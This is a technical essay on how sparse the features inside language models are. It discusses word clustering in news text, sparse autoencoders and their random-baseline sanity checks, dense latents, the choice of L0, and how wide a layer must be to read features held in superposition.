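Words tend to cluster, so they appear in fewer passages than they would if they were scattered at random. With random scattering, a word with a frequency of one in 1,000 would appear in 63 per cent of 1,000-token passages. Church (2000), in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, measured this clustering by splitting Associated Press news articles in half and checking whether a word in the first half appeared again in the second.

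In 78,487 articles from 1990, the word "hostages" appeared in the first half of 1,143 and in the second half of 1,195. It appeared in both halves of 638 articles, compared with about 17 expected if the halves were independent. Of the articles with "hostages" in the first half, 56 per cent also had it in the second, compared with 1.5 per cent of all articles.

Church's best-known example is Manuel Noriega, the Panamanian leader. The chance that an article mentions him is p ≈ 0.006. If mentions were independent, the chance that an article mentions him twice would be p², or about 0.00004. Church estimates it at about 0.75p, or 0.0045, which is more than a hundred times higher.

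How strongly a word clusters depends on its meaning and hardly at all on its frequency. "Kennedy" and "except" were about equally common in the 1990 articles, but if "Kennedy" appeared in the first half of an article, it had a 27 per cent chance of appearing in the second half, compared with 5 per cent for "except". The names and topics used in the usual argument for sparsity are therefore the words that cluster most.

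Church's p is a share of articles, and even an article about Noriega consists mostly of other words, so the clustering of his name doesn't by itself give us a feature that is active on nearly every token. The topic of the article does give us such a feature. Church (2009), in *Repetition and Language Models and Comparable Corpora*, points out that a news article may introduce "Manuel Noriega, former President of Panama" and afterwards write only "Noriega". A model could carry the information from the first mention forward with a feature for "this article is about Noriega" that stays on until the end.

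Suppose that 6 articles in 1,000 are about him, all articles are equally long, and the feature is active on every token of those six. Its frequency is p = 0.006 over the whole corpus, but 1 within those six articles and 0 within the other 994. If the feature were active on tokens at random, as in the toy data, a 500-token article would contain three active tokens on average, and about 95 per cent of articles would contain at least one.

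Other things being equal, the toy model's loss is the same whether a feature's occurrences are clustered or scattered, because the loss adds up errors over inputs regardless of their order. But clustering makes p hard to estimate from a small sample. A random 100 articles have a 55 per cent chance of including none about Noriega, which would give an estimate of zero. Clustering also means that features belonging to the same topic tend to be active together, often for hundreds of tokens at a time, whereas the toy calculation assumes that features are active independently.

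### The same text with different features

"About music" is a sparse feature, and its negation, "not about music", is dense because it is active on all the remaining tokens. Every rare yes-or-no feature has a common negation that carries the same information. If we counted every feature together with its negation, the average feature would be active on half of all tokens.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a network that stores "about music" can obtain the opposite by subtracting it from 1, so it never needs to store both. A yes-or-no feature and its opposite also have the same kurtosis, because swapping yes and no only flips the distribution around its mean. Both have a kurtosis of about 98 if the feature is active on 1 per cent of tokens. In Scherlis and colleagues' model, kurtosis determines whether sharing dimensions is worthwhile, so the choice between a feature and its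 opposite makes no difference.

A more serious choice is whether to treat a quantity as one graded variable or as many separate values. Prieto and colleagues distinguish value-coding features, which hold a quantity such as a coordinate, from presence-coding features, which signal that something is the case. They trained a small network on pairs of cities, taken from the 1,000 most populous in the United States, to predict the compass direction from one to the other (Seattle is north-west of Denver, for example). Although the input could be described with 1,000 rare features, one per city, a linear probe recovered the coordinates of cities outside its training data almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). Keeping only the activation directions that carry coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 per cent, while removing only those directions reduced it to 22 per cent, about chance level.

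So the network mostly used two dense quantities, even though counting rare features would have suggested that it needed superposition. Prieto and colleagues designed the task to favour that result. But much of what language describes also comes in degrees, including dates, sizes, ages and sentiment. "This token is number 517 in the text" is a very rare feature, but a model might represent position with one or a few graded quantities.

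We can describe the same activations with or without superposition, and the activations alone don't determine which description is better. Suppose we number a million people and write each number with 20 binary digits, which is enough because 2²⁰ is just over a million. A layer stores each digit in its own dimension, as +1 or −1. We can describe the layer as holding 20 features that are each positive about half the time, with no superposition. We can also describe it as holding a million features of the form "this is person i", each extremely rare, along a million overlapping directions in 20 dimensions. This second description meets the definition of superposition as long as the layer represents only one person at a time, because a readout with a suitable threshold can then identify that person.

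### Does usefulness for prediction settle it?

A natural reply is that the features to count are those that help a language model predict the next token, since training rewards that and the model doesn't represent arbitrary properties. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would dedicate a neuron to, which also limits which properties count.

The reply works well for the million people. Many words become more likely when the person is Martin Luther King, but no word becomes more likely because the seventh digit of someone's arbitrary number is 1. The facts about one person are also largely unrelated to the facts about another, so a few graded variables can't represent them. The claim that useful features are rare seems secure to me for names and the facts attached to them.

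It works less well for graded quantities. In the city experiment, the dense description was the useful one because the task required coordinates. Naming each city's mayor would have required something closer to one feature per city. Whether the useful features are sparse therefore depends on the task, and next-token prediction includes tasks of both kinds.

A single rare feature also tends to do little to reduce the average loss. If it is active on one token in a million, it has to help 100,000 times as much per use as a feature active on one token in ten to make the same difference. Rare features matter because there are so many of them. In the Zipf example, every word after rank 10,000 is rarer than one token in 100,000, but together these words make up 14 per cent of all tokens, and a model that ignored them would do badly on those tokens.

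Some circularity remains even if we count only useful features. When a model could represent the same information densely or sparsely, the sparse version causes less interference if dimensions are scarce. Training may therefore favor sparse features, in which case their sparsity would be partly a result of sharing dimensions as well as a cause of it. The explanation of superposition would then depend both on text allowing a sparse description and on training finding it.

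The usual methods for finding features in a trained model also search for sparse descriptions, so looking inside the model doesn't automatically avoid the circularity. Deng and colleagues, for example, decompose activations by minimising reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients, much as Olshausen and Field did with images. Such a method returns a fairly sparse description for many kinds of data, so its result is informative only when compared with its result on data known not to be sparse.

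## How sparse features are inside trained language models

Researchers usually estimate a trained model's features by searching for a dictionary, a large set of directions chosen so that a few at a time are enough to rebuild each activation vector. This search favours sparse descriptions whatever the data, so researchers have to compare its results with those it returns for noise, untrained networks and random directions.

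### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent single words, before they applied it to language models. Deng and colleagues credit Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Arora and colleagues (2018) with developing the idea that word vectors are sums of a few feature directions.

Their own method takes a collection of activation vectors and looks for a dictionary Φ, together with coefficients α for each vector h, that minimise the average of

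‖h − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁.

Each column of Φ is a direction of length 1, and every coefficient is zero or positive. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the coefficients, which stands in for the number of active directions because that is much harder to minimise. To find the coefficients for a vector h, the algorithm picks the direction with the largest dot product with h and gives it a coefficient equal to that dot product minus λ/2. It then subtracts this direction's contribution from h and repeats on the remainder until the next coefficient would not be positive. A larger λ stops the algorithm sooner, which leaves fewer active directions and a worse reconstruction.

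A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this step-by-step search with one pass through a small network:

z = σ(Eh + c),

ĥ = Dz + d.

Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. The function σ sets most latents to zero. Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ, with either a penalty such as λ‖z‖₁ or a limit on how many latents may be active. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for every token. A BatchTopK SAE limits the average number of active latents per token across a batch, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes any latent below a learned threshold. Researchers have trained SAEs on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

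L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. If the dictionary has N latents, the average latent is active on a fraction L0/N of tokens. Researchers choose N before training and set L0 directly or by adjusting the penalty. These two choices determine the average frequency of the latents, regardless of what the model contains.

Two studies tested SAEs in different settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes.

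| Study and model | Dimensions | Latents | L0 | Average latent active on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 80 to 320 | 1 token in 920 to 1 in 230 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 131,072 | 80 to 320 | 1 token in 1,640 to 1 in 410 |
| Heap and colleagues, Pythia-6.9b | 4,096 | 262,144 | 32 | 1 token in 8,190 |

Pythia's average latent is up to 35 times rarer than Gemma's, but Pythia's features aren't necessarily rarer. We learn more about feature sparsity from how accurately a dictionary reconstructs the activations at a given L0, and from how unevenly activity is spread across the latents.

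### A comparison with Gaussian noise

Deng and colleagues wanted a score that would come out at about k for data made from k fully active features. They tried four.

The simplest score was the number of non-zero coefficients, but it overestimated the true number on synthetic data. The second, the final value of the training objective, changes when all activations grow by the same factor, so it is not comparable between models. The third, the average coefficient norm, divides the sum of the coefficients by the largest one. Coefficients of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 3, since two features at half strength count as one. The fourth, the normalised loss, divides the whole objective by λ times the largest coefficient. It equals the third score when the reconstruction is perfect and otherwise adds a penalty, which made it more stable when λ changed.

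To calibrate the scores, they generated vectors in 256 dimensions from 1,024 random directions. Each feature was active independently with a strength between 0 and 1, so the correct score was half the average number of active features. The last two scores stayed close to the correct value up to about 20 and then levelled off. On this data, a score of 20 means about 40 active features of varying strength, and a layer with many more active features might score only a little higher. The accurate range ended near 16 with a dictionary twice as large, and near 32 with twice as many true features. Deng and colleagues warn that the method may deteriorate under heavy superposition, when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sums of sparse features then start to look Gaussian.

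They also tested the scores on three datasets with no sparse features. One was Gaussian, another had heavy tails but no preferred directions, and in the third every coordinate was +1 or −1, as in the binary code for a million people in the previous section. The last two scores clearly separated all three datasets from the sparse data.

The first real data were token embeddings, the vectors that represent each vocabulary item before the model's layers process it. They came from four sizes of BERT, three TinyStories models (small models trained on simple stories) and several GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. With eight times as many dictionary elements as embedding dimensions, sparse coding explained more than 90 per cent of the variance in every model. The normalised loss was far below the value for Gaussian data and within the range where the calibration had worked. If the linear picture is right,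 each token embedding therefore combines a few dozen features at most. The number of active features grew with the number of dimensions, but more slowly. The three largest components of GPT-2's embedding for "season" were easy to interpret as television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time.

This result is weak evidence about running text. It weights every vocabulary item equally, so a word that occurs once in a million tokens counts as much as "the". An embedding also contains no information about context, such as the topic of the passage or the subject of the sentence.

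The Gaussian control has a weakness too: its variance is the same in every direction, whereas a model's embeddings might vary mostly in relatively few directions. Such embeddings would need fewer components than the control even if they had no sparse structure. A stricter control would be Gaussian data with the same covariance as the embeddings.

Deng and colleagues then examined every layer of the four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, using dictionaries with 16 times as many elements as there were dimensions. They chose λ so that the dictionary explained at least 98 per cent of the variance. All layers were sparse. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. Activity increased with depth until the last layers, which were sparser again. They suggest that the middle layers detect many higher-level features and the last ones keep only those needed to predict the next token.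 However, BERT fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, so models trained on next-token prediction may not follow the same pattern.

### Features that are active on much of the text

An average frequency can hide large differences between features. Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic data to imitate the long-tailed feature frequencies of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They spread the feature frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one input in 316,000 to one in 16. The average frequency is about one in 160, but the median is only one in 2,240. The 19 per cent of features that are active on more than 1 per cent of inputs account for 84 per cent of all activity.

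A dictionary may also contain dead latents, which are almost never active and shouldn't count as features. Dead latents were uncommon in the SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues. In the fully trained ones, 0.1 per cent of latents were active on less than one token in a million.

Some latents in real SAEs are active far more often than one token in 16. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a dense latent as one that is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Its counts for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B imply roughly 100 dense latents in a dictionary of about 16,000. That is well under 1 per cent of the dictionary, but on average at least ten of these latents are active on each token.

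Dense latents seem to come from particular directions in the residual stream rather than being a by-product of SAE training. To test this, Sun and colleagues took the dense latents of an SAE for layer 25, removed the subspace they span from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparse latents, dense latents appeared as before.

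Many dense latents form antipodal pairs, and most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens have an almost exactly opposite partner. In the toy model, the two members of a pair are separate features, but Sun and colleagues interpret each pair of latents as describing a single line. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If we counted each latent as a feature, we would count two features in one dimension and might report superposition where the model has only one graded variable.

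Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues could explain track several of the ever-present properties we expected from the previous section. These include latents that track a token's distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole input, and latents in early layers that separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.

Other dense latents relate to the model's output instead of the text it has read. In layer 25, about 20 per cent of them promote or suppress possible next tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another 40 per cent lie partly in directions that the model's final matrix maps almost to zero. These directions can still affect the prediction because the model rescales the whole vector before applying that matrix. A larger component in one of these directions therefore shrinks all the others, which makes the prediction less certain.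 When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, the model became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they held the rescaling fixed. A count of properties of text would not include these signals.

Some latents in the middle layers are harder to classify as dense or sparse. They stay on for long stretches of text, but their apparent meaning changes between documents. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked another language model which examples the new output resembled. For the most responsive pairs, that model rated the answer unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts.

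If these directions really take on whatever concept the text is about, each direction is dense even though the concepts it carries are rare. Sun and colleagues don't rule out that each direction instead has a general meaning that is hard to describe. They explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### The same scores from untrained transformers

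SAEs clearly find something in trained models, but they may find much of it in any network that processes text. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in several versions:

- the trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
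- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control, which kept the trained weights but gave each *occurrence* of a token a new random embedding.

Every SAE in the main experiments was a TopK SAE with exactly 32 active latents per token, so L0 was the same for all versions. The versions could still differ in how well 32 latents reconstructed the activations and how easy the latents were to interpret. To measure interpretability, one language model described a latent from examples, and a model then used the description to judge which marked tokens activated it.

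For Pythia-6.9b, these interpretability scores were about the same for the trained and randomised models, while the control scored near chance. The trained and randomised models were also generally closer to each other in reconstruction accuracy than either was to the control. The interpretability gap between trained and randomised models was wider in the smallest models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers had found a clear difference.

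An SAE can thus find sparse, interpretable features in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that the input is already sparse and random layers preserve that sparsity. If h = Wx for sparse feature values x, multiplying h by any matrix A gives (AW)x, which changes the feature directions but leaves x the same.

The randomised embeddings are an extreme case. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and each gets a random vector in at most 4,096 dimensions. Only one token occupies each position, so this counts as superposition for the same reason as the binary code for a million people. The sparsity of language makes the overlapping vectors readable, but training did not cause the overlap. Finding sparse features in superposition inside a trained model therefore does not show that the model learned to store them that way because they were sparse.

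The second possible reason is that random networks with ReLUs make their outputs easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues generated 256-dimensional data from 512 features, with an average of five active at a time, and passed it through an untrained two-layer network. SAEs described the original data far more sparsely than Gaussian data at the same accuracy, but the difference was small after both had passed through the network, because the Gaussian data had also become easier to describe. This weakens the comparison of BERT's later layers with plain Gaussian noise, since some of the apparent sparsity could come from the layers themselves.

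Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated trained models from randomised ones, which was how widely each latent's strongest activations spread over different tokens. This spread increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones, whose latents tended to respond to single words, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". Only trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well, such as one in layer 8 that responded to phrases about economic development.

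### Random directions in place of learned ones

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, they trained the directions but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting values at 0.8 or above.

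| JumpReLU SAE, Gemma-2-2B, L0 = 160 | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% |
| Soft-frozen directions | 79% |
| Frozen encoder | 60% |
| Frozen directions | 58% |

Frozen random directions can explain 58 per cent of the variance partly because the SAE can choose among 73,728 of them. By a rough calculation, the 160 random directions that best match a vector of pure Gaussian noise in 2,304 dimensions would explain about 40 per cent of it. The fully trained SAE explains 85 per cent of the variance in Gemma's activations, and I think the gap between 58 and 85 per cent is good evidence that the activations favour certain directions.

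On other tests, the frozen SAEs did about as well as fully trained ones. With BatchTopK SAEs, descriptions of soft-frozen latents were 88 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent for fully trained ones. Frozen and learned directions both reached 70 per cent at L0 = 225 in detecting a labelled concept (such as sentiment or programming language) from a single latent, where guessing gives 50 per cent. With tens of thousands of latents, at least one is likely to match any common concept by chance.

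The soft-frozen result is easy to overrate. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36 per cent of its squared length can lie along a new direction. That leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal. The result shows that an SAE can do well without moving its directions all the way to the true features, but it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

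### How many latents should be active

Papers on SAEs usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features that are really active, and that an SAE trained with an incorrect L0 learns the wrong features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso first tested this on five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each active 40 per cent of the time, so that two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with L0 = 2 found all five. They then started an SAE from this correct solution and trained it with L0 = 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each absorbed a little of the first one. When an SAE has too few active latents to represent every feature present, it reduces its error by letting the latent for one feature also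 partly represent features that usually occur with it. When they instead made the first feature tend not to occur with the others, the latents absorbed a negative amount of it.

A larger test had 50 features, with an average of 11 active. At L0 = 5, a trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE made from the true features. When L0 is too low, training therefore moves the SAE away from the true features, because worse features can give a better reconstruction. At L0 = 18, some latents were also mixed, but many were still correct.

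Mixed latents resemble one another because several of them contain parts of the same features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose choosing the L0 at which the latents' directions are least similar on average. In the larger test, the directions were least similar at the true L0 of 11. For Gemma-2-2b, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which SAE latents best detected labelled concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low.

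Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the number of active features instead of setting it in advance. If its conclusion is right, real models have more features active at once than published L0 values suggest. But its main toy experiments use orthogonal features in a space with room for all of them, so we should be less confident that the same signal indicates the true number when features are in superposition.

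*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why the number of active SAE latents might be lower than the number of active features. It analyses a simple SAE with no bias or sparsity penalty, applied to features arranged in antipodal pairs or polygons. The SAE's best solution has the correct directions but can still return the wrong values. For example, suppose three features share a plane at 120 degrees to each other and have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their contributions partly cancel, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, so only one latent is active even though all three features are.

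Such errors disappear when no two features are ever active together. Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE recovers every feature in the limit as S approaches 1, and argue that it generally fails to otherwise. If so, SAEs would measure sparsity most reliably where features are already extremely sparse. Practical SAEs have biases and other activation functions that may reduce the problem, so the result is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size.

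An SAE with the correct L0 can still fail to learn the right features. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, each active on 0.625 per cent of inputs, so 20 were active on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, but three other designs recovered almost none while still explaining about 67 per cent of the variance. One of these, the BatchTopK SAE, matched only three features with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

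The failed SAEs still gave the correct number of active features and the correct average frequency, because Korznikov and colleagues had supplied both. Someone who looked only at those two figures would have thought the measurement had worked.

When feature frequencies were unequal, as in the long-tailed distribution above, the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features and the other SAEs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If SAEs for language models behave similarly, they will miss many of the rare names and facts that are the best evidence for sparsity, and features will look more common than they are when judged by the latents the SAEs find.

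The synthetic test is demanding because it has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 20 per cent. An L0 of 160 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions gives a ratio of 7 per cent. But the true number of active features in Gemma is unknown, so we can't conclude that recovery is easier there.

### The variance that dictionaries leave out

Even the fully trained SAE for Gemma left 15 per cent of the variance unexplained at L0 = 160. Researchers sometimes call this remainder "dark matter", as in the title of *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). L0 counts only the latents needed for the part that the dictionary explains, so the true number of active features depends on what is in the remainder. That number could be far above 160 if the remainder comes from many weak features, but it might be close to 160 if the remainder comes from a few dense quantities that the dictionary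 represents badly.

A poor dictionary can leave variance unexplained even when the data consist of sparse features. In the synthetic test with unequal frequencies, each vector was a sum of about 20 features with no added noise, yet the SAEs left 29 per cent of the variance unexplained. The remainder alone is therefore not evidence that activations lack sparse features.

The main evidence for sparse structure in trained models is therefore the gap between learned and random directions, along with the abstract latents that untrained transformers lack. Neither shows how many features a model has or how many are active on a token. For Gemma-2-2B, the available figures show only that 160 active latents from a dictionary of 73,728 can account for 85 per cent of the variance in one layer. The errors described by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and by Cui and colleagues would both mean that the true number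 of active features is higher than 160. Because some pairs of dense latents describe a single line, the dictionary also has somewhat fewer separate features than latents.

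## From measured sparsity to the toy model's parameter

Suppose we could list all n features in one layer of a language model, along with the share of tokens on which each is active. The toy model's standard experiments use a single sparsity S for all features, so we would have to reduce these n frequencies to one number before using the experiments to predict what the layer does.

A hypothetical layer shows how much this would discard. It has n = 1,000,000 features in m = 4,096 dimensions, with k = 100 active on an average token. Nobody has measured n or k in a real model, but 100 is within the range of L0 values in published SAEs. On average, a feature is active on a fraction p = k/n = 0.0001 of tokens, so the average S is 0.9999.

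Now suppose the frequencies follow Zipf's law, capped at 1. The seven most common features are then active on every token, and the rarest is active on one token in 127,000. About 92 per cent of the features are rarer than average. About 790 features are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens, and they account for 44 of the 100 active features on an average token. The average frequency of 0.0001 doesn't describe either the features that are always active, which gain nothing from sharing a dimension in the toy model, or those active on one token in 100,000, which gain a great deal.

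### The same p with different active counts

Even if all features were equally frequent, how much they interfere would depend on the number of active features and the number of dimensions, not on p alone. Assume the features are independent, their directions are random unit vectors, and every active feature has the value 1. The inner product of two random directions in m dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/m. When k features are active, the interference on an inactive feature is the sum of k such inner products, so its standard deviation is √(k/m).

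In the example, the standard deviation of the interference is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. Suppose that a readout classifies a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, halfway between the correct readings of 0 and 1. An inactive feature is then a false positive if its interference exceeds 3.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.0007. With 999,900 inactive features, the readout produces about 690 false positives alongside the 100 active features.

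The next table keeps p at 0.0001 and m at 4,096 and changes only the number of features.

| Features, n | Average active, k | Chance that at most one is active | Standard deviation of interference | False positives at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 74% | 0.02 | practically none |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 0.05 | practically none |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴² | 0.16 | 690 |
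| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | below 10⁻⁴³¹ | 0.49 | 1.6 million |

All four layers have S = 0.9999. Reading the features is trivial in the smallest layer and hopeless in the largest.

The result is also very sensitive to k. With a million features, halving k to 50 reduces the false positives from 690 to about 3, and doubling it to 200 raises them to about 11,800. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a single model had L0 values from 80 to 320, also a fourfold range. The uncertainty about k therefore leaves open whether a simple readout could use the layer.

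The readout in the main example does much better with a threshold of 0.74, making about one false positive and missing about five of the 100 active features. The negative bias in the toy model acts as this kind of threshold. The threshold works so well here only because every active feature has the value 1. If the values are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the original toy data, a threshold of 0.43 leaves one false positive, but about 43 of the 100 active features fall below it.

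### Small groups of interfering features

The toy-model argument concerns inputs with at most one active feature. In the example, such inputs have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴², so the argument does not apply directly. As mentioned earlier, Elhage and colleagues reply that features interfere only within small groups.

At 244 features per dimension, a group can't have only a few members. For any n unit vectors in m dimensions, the squared inner products over all ordered pairs, including each vector with itself, add up to at least n²/m. The average feature's share of this total is at least n/m = 244, of which 1 comes from the feature itself. No squared inner product can exceed 1, so the average feature must overlap with at least 243 others. The pairs and pentagons in the toy experiments had only 2 and 2.5 features per dimension, respectively.

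The reply is stronger if a group can have many features in few dimensions. If the 4,096 dimensions are divided into groups of ten, each group has about 2,440 features. On average 0.24 of these are active, and on 97 per cent of tokens at most one is. The original explanation could then apply to each group separately, but an active feature would still share its group with another active one about 22 per cent of the time. Grouping concentrates interference on fewer pairs of features, but the average variance of the interference remains at least about k/m, as with random directions.

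It isn't clear that training produces such groups when many features are active at once. *Emergent phases of superposition* trained toy networks with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active at a time. It predicted the loss by treating interference from all the active features as Gaussian noise, and the predictions came close to the trained networks' losses. This is consistent with each feature receiving a little interference from many others. It doesn't rule out groups, because the paper compared only losses and the number of features represented, not the pattern of overlaps.

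### When storing every feature pays

The same work gives a condition for sharing that does not require most inputs to have at most one active feature. Consider the choice for a single feature. Leaving it out costs about p times the average squared value of an active feature, whatever the width of the layer. Storing it exposes it to interference, which falls as the layer gets wider. If active values are uniform between 0 and 2, as in these experiments, the formulas in *Emergent phases of superposition* for large layers imply

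cost of storing / cost of leaving out ≈ ½ · (k/m) · log(n/k),

where the logarithm is natural and k is much larger than 1 but much smaller than m. In the example the ratio is about 0.11. A network that stored all million features would therefore have about a ninth of the loss of one that stored none. Giving 4,096 features a dimension each and dropping the rest would reduce the loss by only 0.4 per cent.

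Much of the original conclusion therefore still holds. Sharing dimensions can be worthwhile in a layer with 100 active features, even though almost every input activates at least two. But a small p is no longer enough. The ratio depends on the active count through k/m, and on p only through the logarithm, since n/k = 1/p. Keeping k at 100 while making the features a hundred times rarer requires 100 million of them, and raises the ratio from 0.11 to 0.17. At a fixed active count, rarer features make storage slightly less attractive, because there are more of them to tell apart.

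The trained networks moved from partial to full representation at a critical width that grows in proportion to k log(n/k). Networks narrower than that still represented more features than they had dimensions, so they were also in superposition.

In the theory, the loss above the critical width grows roughly as the square of k. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* reported earlier experiments in which the loss was roughly proportional to k. Those networks had at most about 7.5 active features on average, and the features occurred with unequal frequencies, so the faster growth may appear only when many features are active.

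Unequal frequencies raise the critical width but lower the loss. In training, common features get longer directions and are more likely to be represented at all. The Zipf version of the example suggests why the loss falls. If the 790 features active on more than 1 per cent of tokens get a dimension each, about 3,300 dimensions remain for the others, and only 56 of those others are active on an average token. The standard deviation of their interference drops to 0.13, and the number of false positives at a threshold of 0.5 drops from 690 to about 60. Using the average frequency for every feature would make the layer look more crowded than it needs to be.

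### How the layer's features are read

So far the readout has been a projection followed by a threshold. More elaborate decoders can recover the same features from far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing is the standard case, where the decoder finds the feature values that reproduce the activation vector h with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, this recovers every combination of up to k active features exactly, and the required width is only of order k log(n/k). In the example, k log(n/k) is about 920, before multiplying by a constant that the formula leaves out.

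A single linear readout needs a much wider layer. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how wide a layer must be if each feature has one fixed reading direction and every reading must be accurate to within ε for every combination of up to k active features. In the worst combination, the overlaps between a feature's reading direction and the other active features all push the reading the same way, so keeping each overlap below ε/k is sufficient. For a fixed ε, random directions meet this condition once the width is of order k² log n.

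No other arrangement can do much better. Garg and colleagues prove that the width m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), even if features are read along different directions from those that store them. Their proof uses the table of inner products between reading and storing directions, which should be close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. The table's rank is at most m. If m is too small, every large subset of features contains a pair with a sizeable overlap. There are then so many such pairs that some feature overlaps with k others that all shift its reading in the same direction.

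A similar bound holds when the readout includes a bias and an activation function and only has to decide whether each feature is present. This is consistent with the toy model, where sharing dimensions reduced the loss because of the ReLU and the bias. The toy model's loss is an average over inputs, and a readout can have a low average loss while failing badly on a few combinations of features.

For the example, the lower bound gives 20,000 before constants, but this is not a proven minimum because the theorem applies only when the permitted error exceeds √5 · k^1.5/√n, which here is about 2.2. An error that large is useless for features between −1 and 1, since a readout that always returned 0 would be wrong by at most 1. For a permitted error of 0.5 and 100 active features, the theorem would apply only with more than 20 million features.

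A model of language has little need to read every conceivable combination of features correctly. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, a paper from September 2026, instead fixes one set of active features and asks how often randomly drawn directions allow accurate readings. Without noise, all n readings are accurate to within ε, with a failure probability of at most δ, if

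m ≥ (2k/ε²) · log(2n/δ).

The width now grows in proportion to k rather than k². To test the theory, Vompa ran 40,000 trials at each of many settings with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 dimensions. A Gaussian estimate of the failure rate became accurate as failures became rare.

The order of growth alone would be misleading here. In the example, k log n is about 1,380, well below the available 4,096 dimensions, but the full formula gives about 13,400 with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. That width is sufficient but not necessary, and the Gaussian estimate lowers the requirement to about 11,400. Both figures are consistent with the 690 false positives at a width of 4,096.

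| Readout | What it must recover | Width for the example | Constants included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse optimization | Every combination | 920 | No |
| Linear (Vompa) | A typical input, with 10% failure | 13,400 | Yes |
| Linear, lower bound (Garg and colleagues) | Every combination | 20,000, outside the theorem's range | No |
| Linear, upper bound (Garg and colleagues) | Every combination | 138,000 | No |

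For the ReLU readout that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse, the limit for random inputs is of order m/log n, or about 300 active features in the example. If Gaussian directions must work for every combination of active features, the limit is of order √(m/log n), or about 17. The example has 100 active features, which is between the two limits. Constant factors also matter here, since even the best threshold above left several errors per token.

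Shi and colleagues observe that bounds which seem to conflict often assume different decoders, distributions of feature values or permitted errors. All three are uncertain for a language model. A neuron in the next layer reads the residual stream with one linear map, a bias and an activation function, which favours the bounds for linear decoding. Vompa points out that transformers can in principle carry out iterative sparse decoding over several steps, which would let them use features packed too densely for a single linear step to read. It does not follow that trained language models do this, but if they do, an ordinary SAE might miss those features because its encoder takes only one step.

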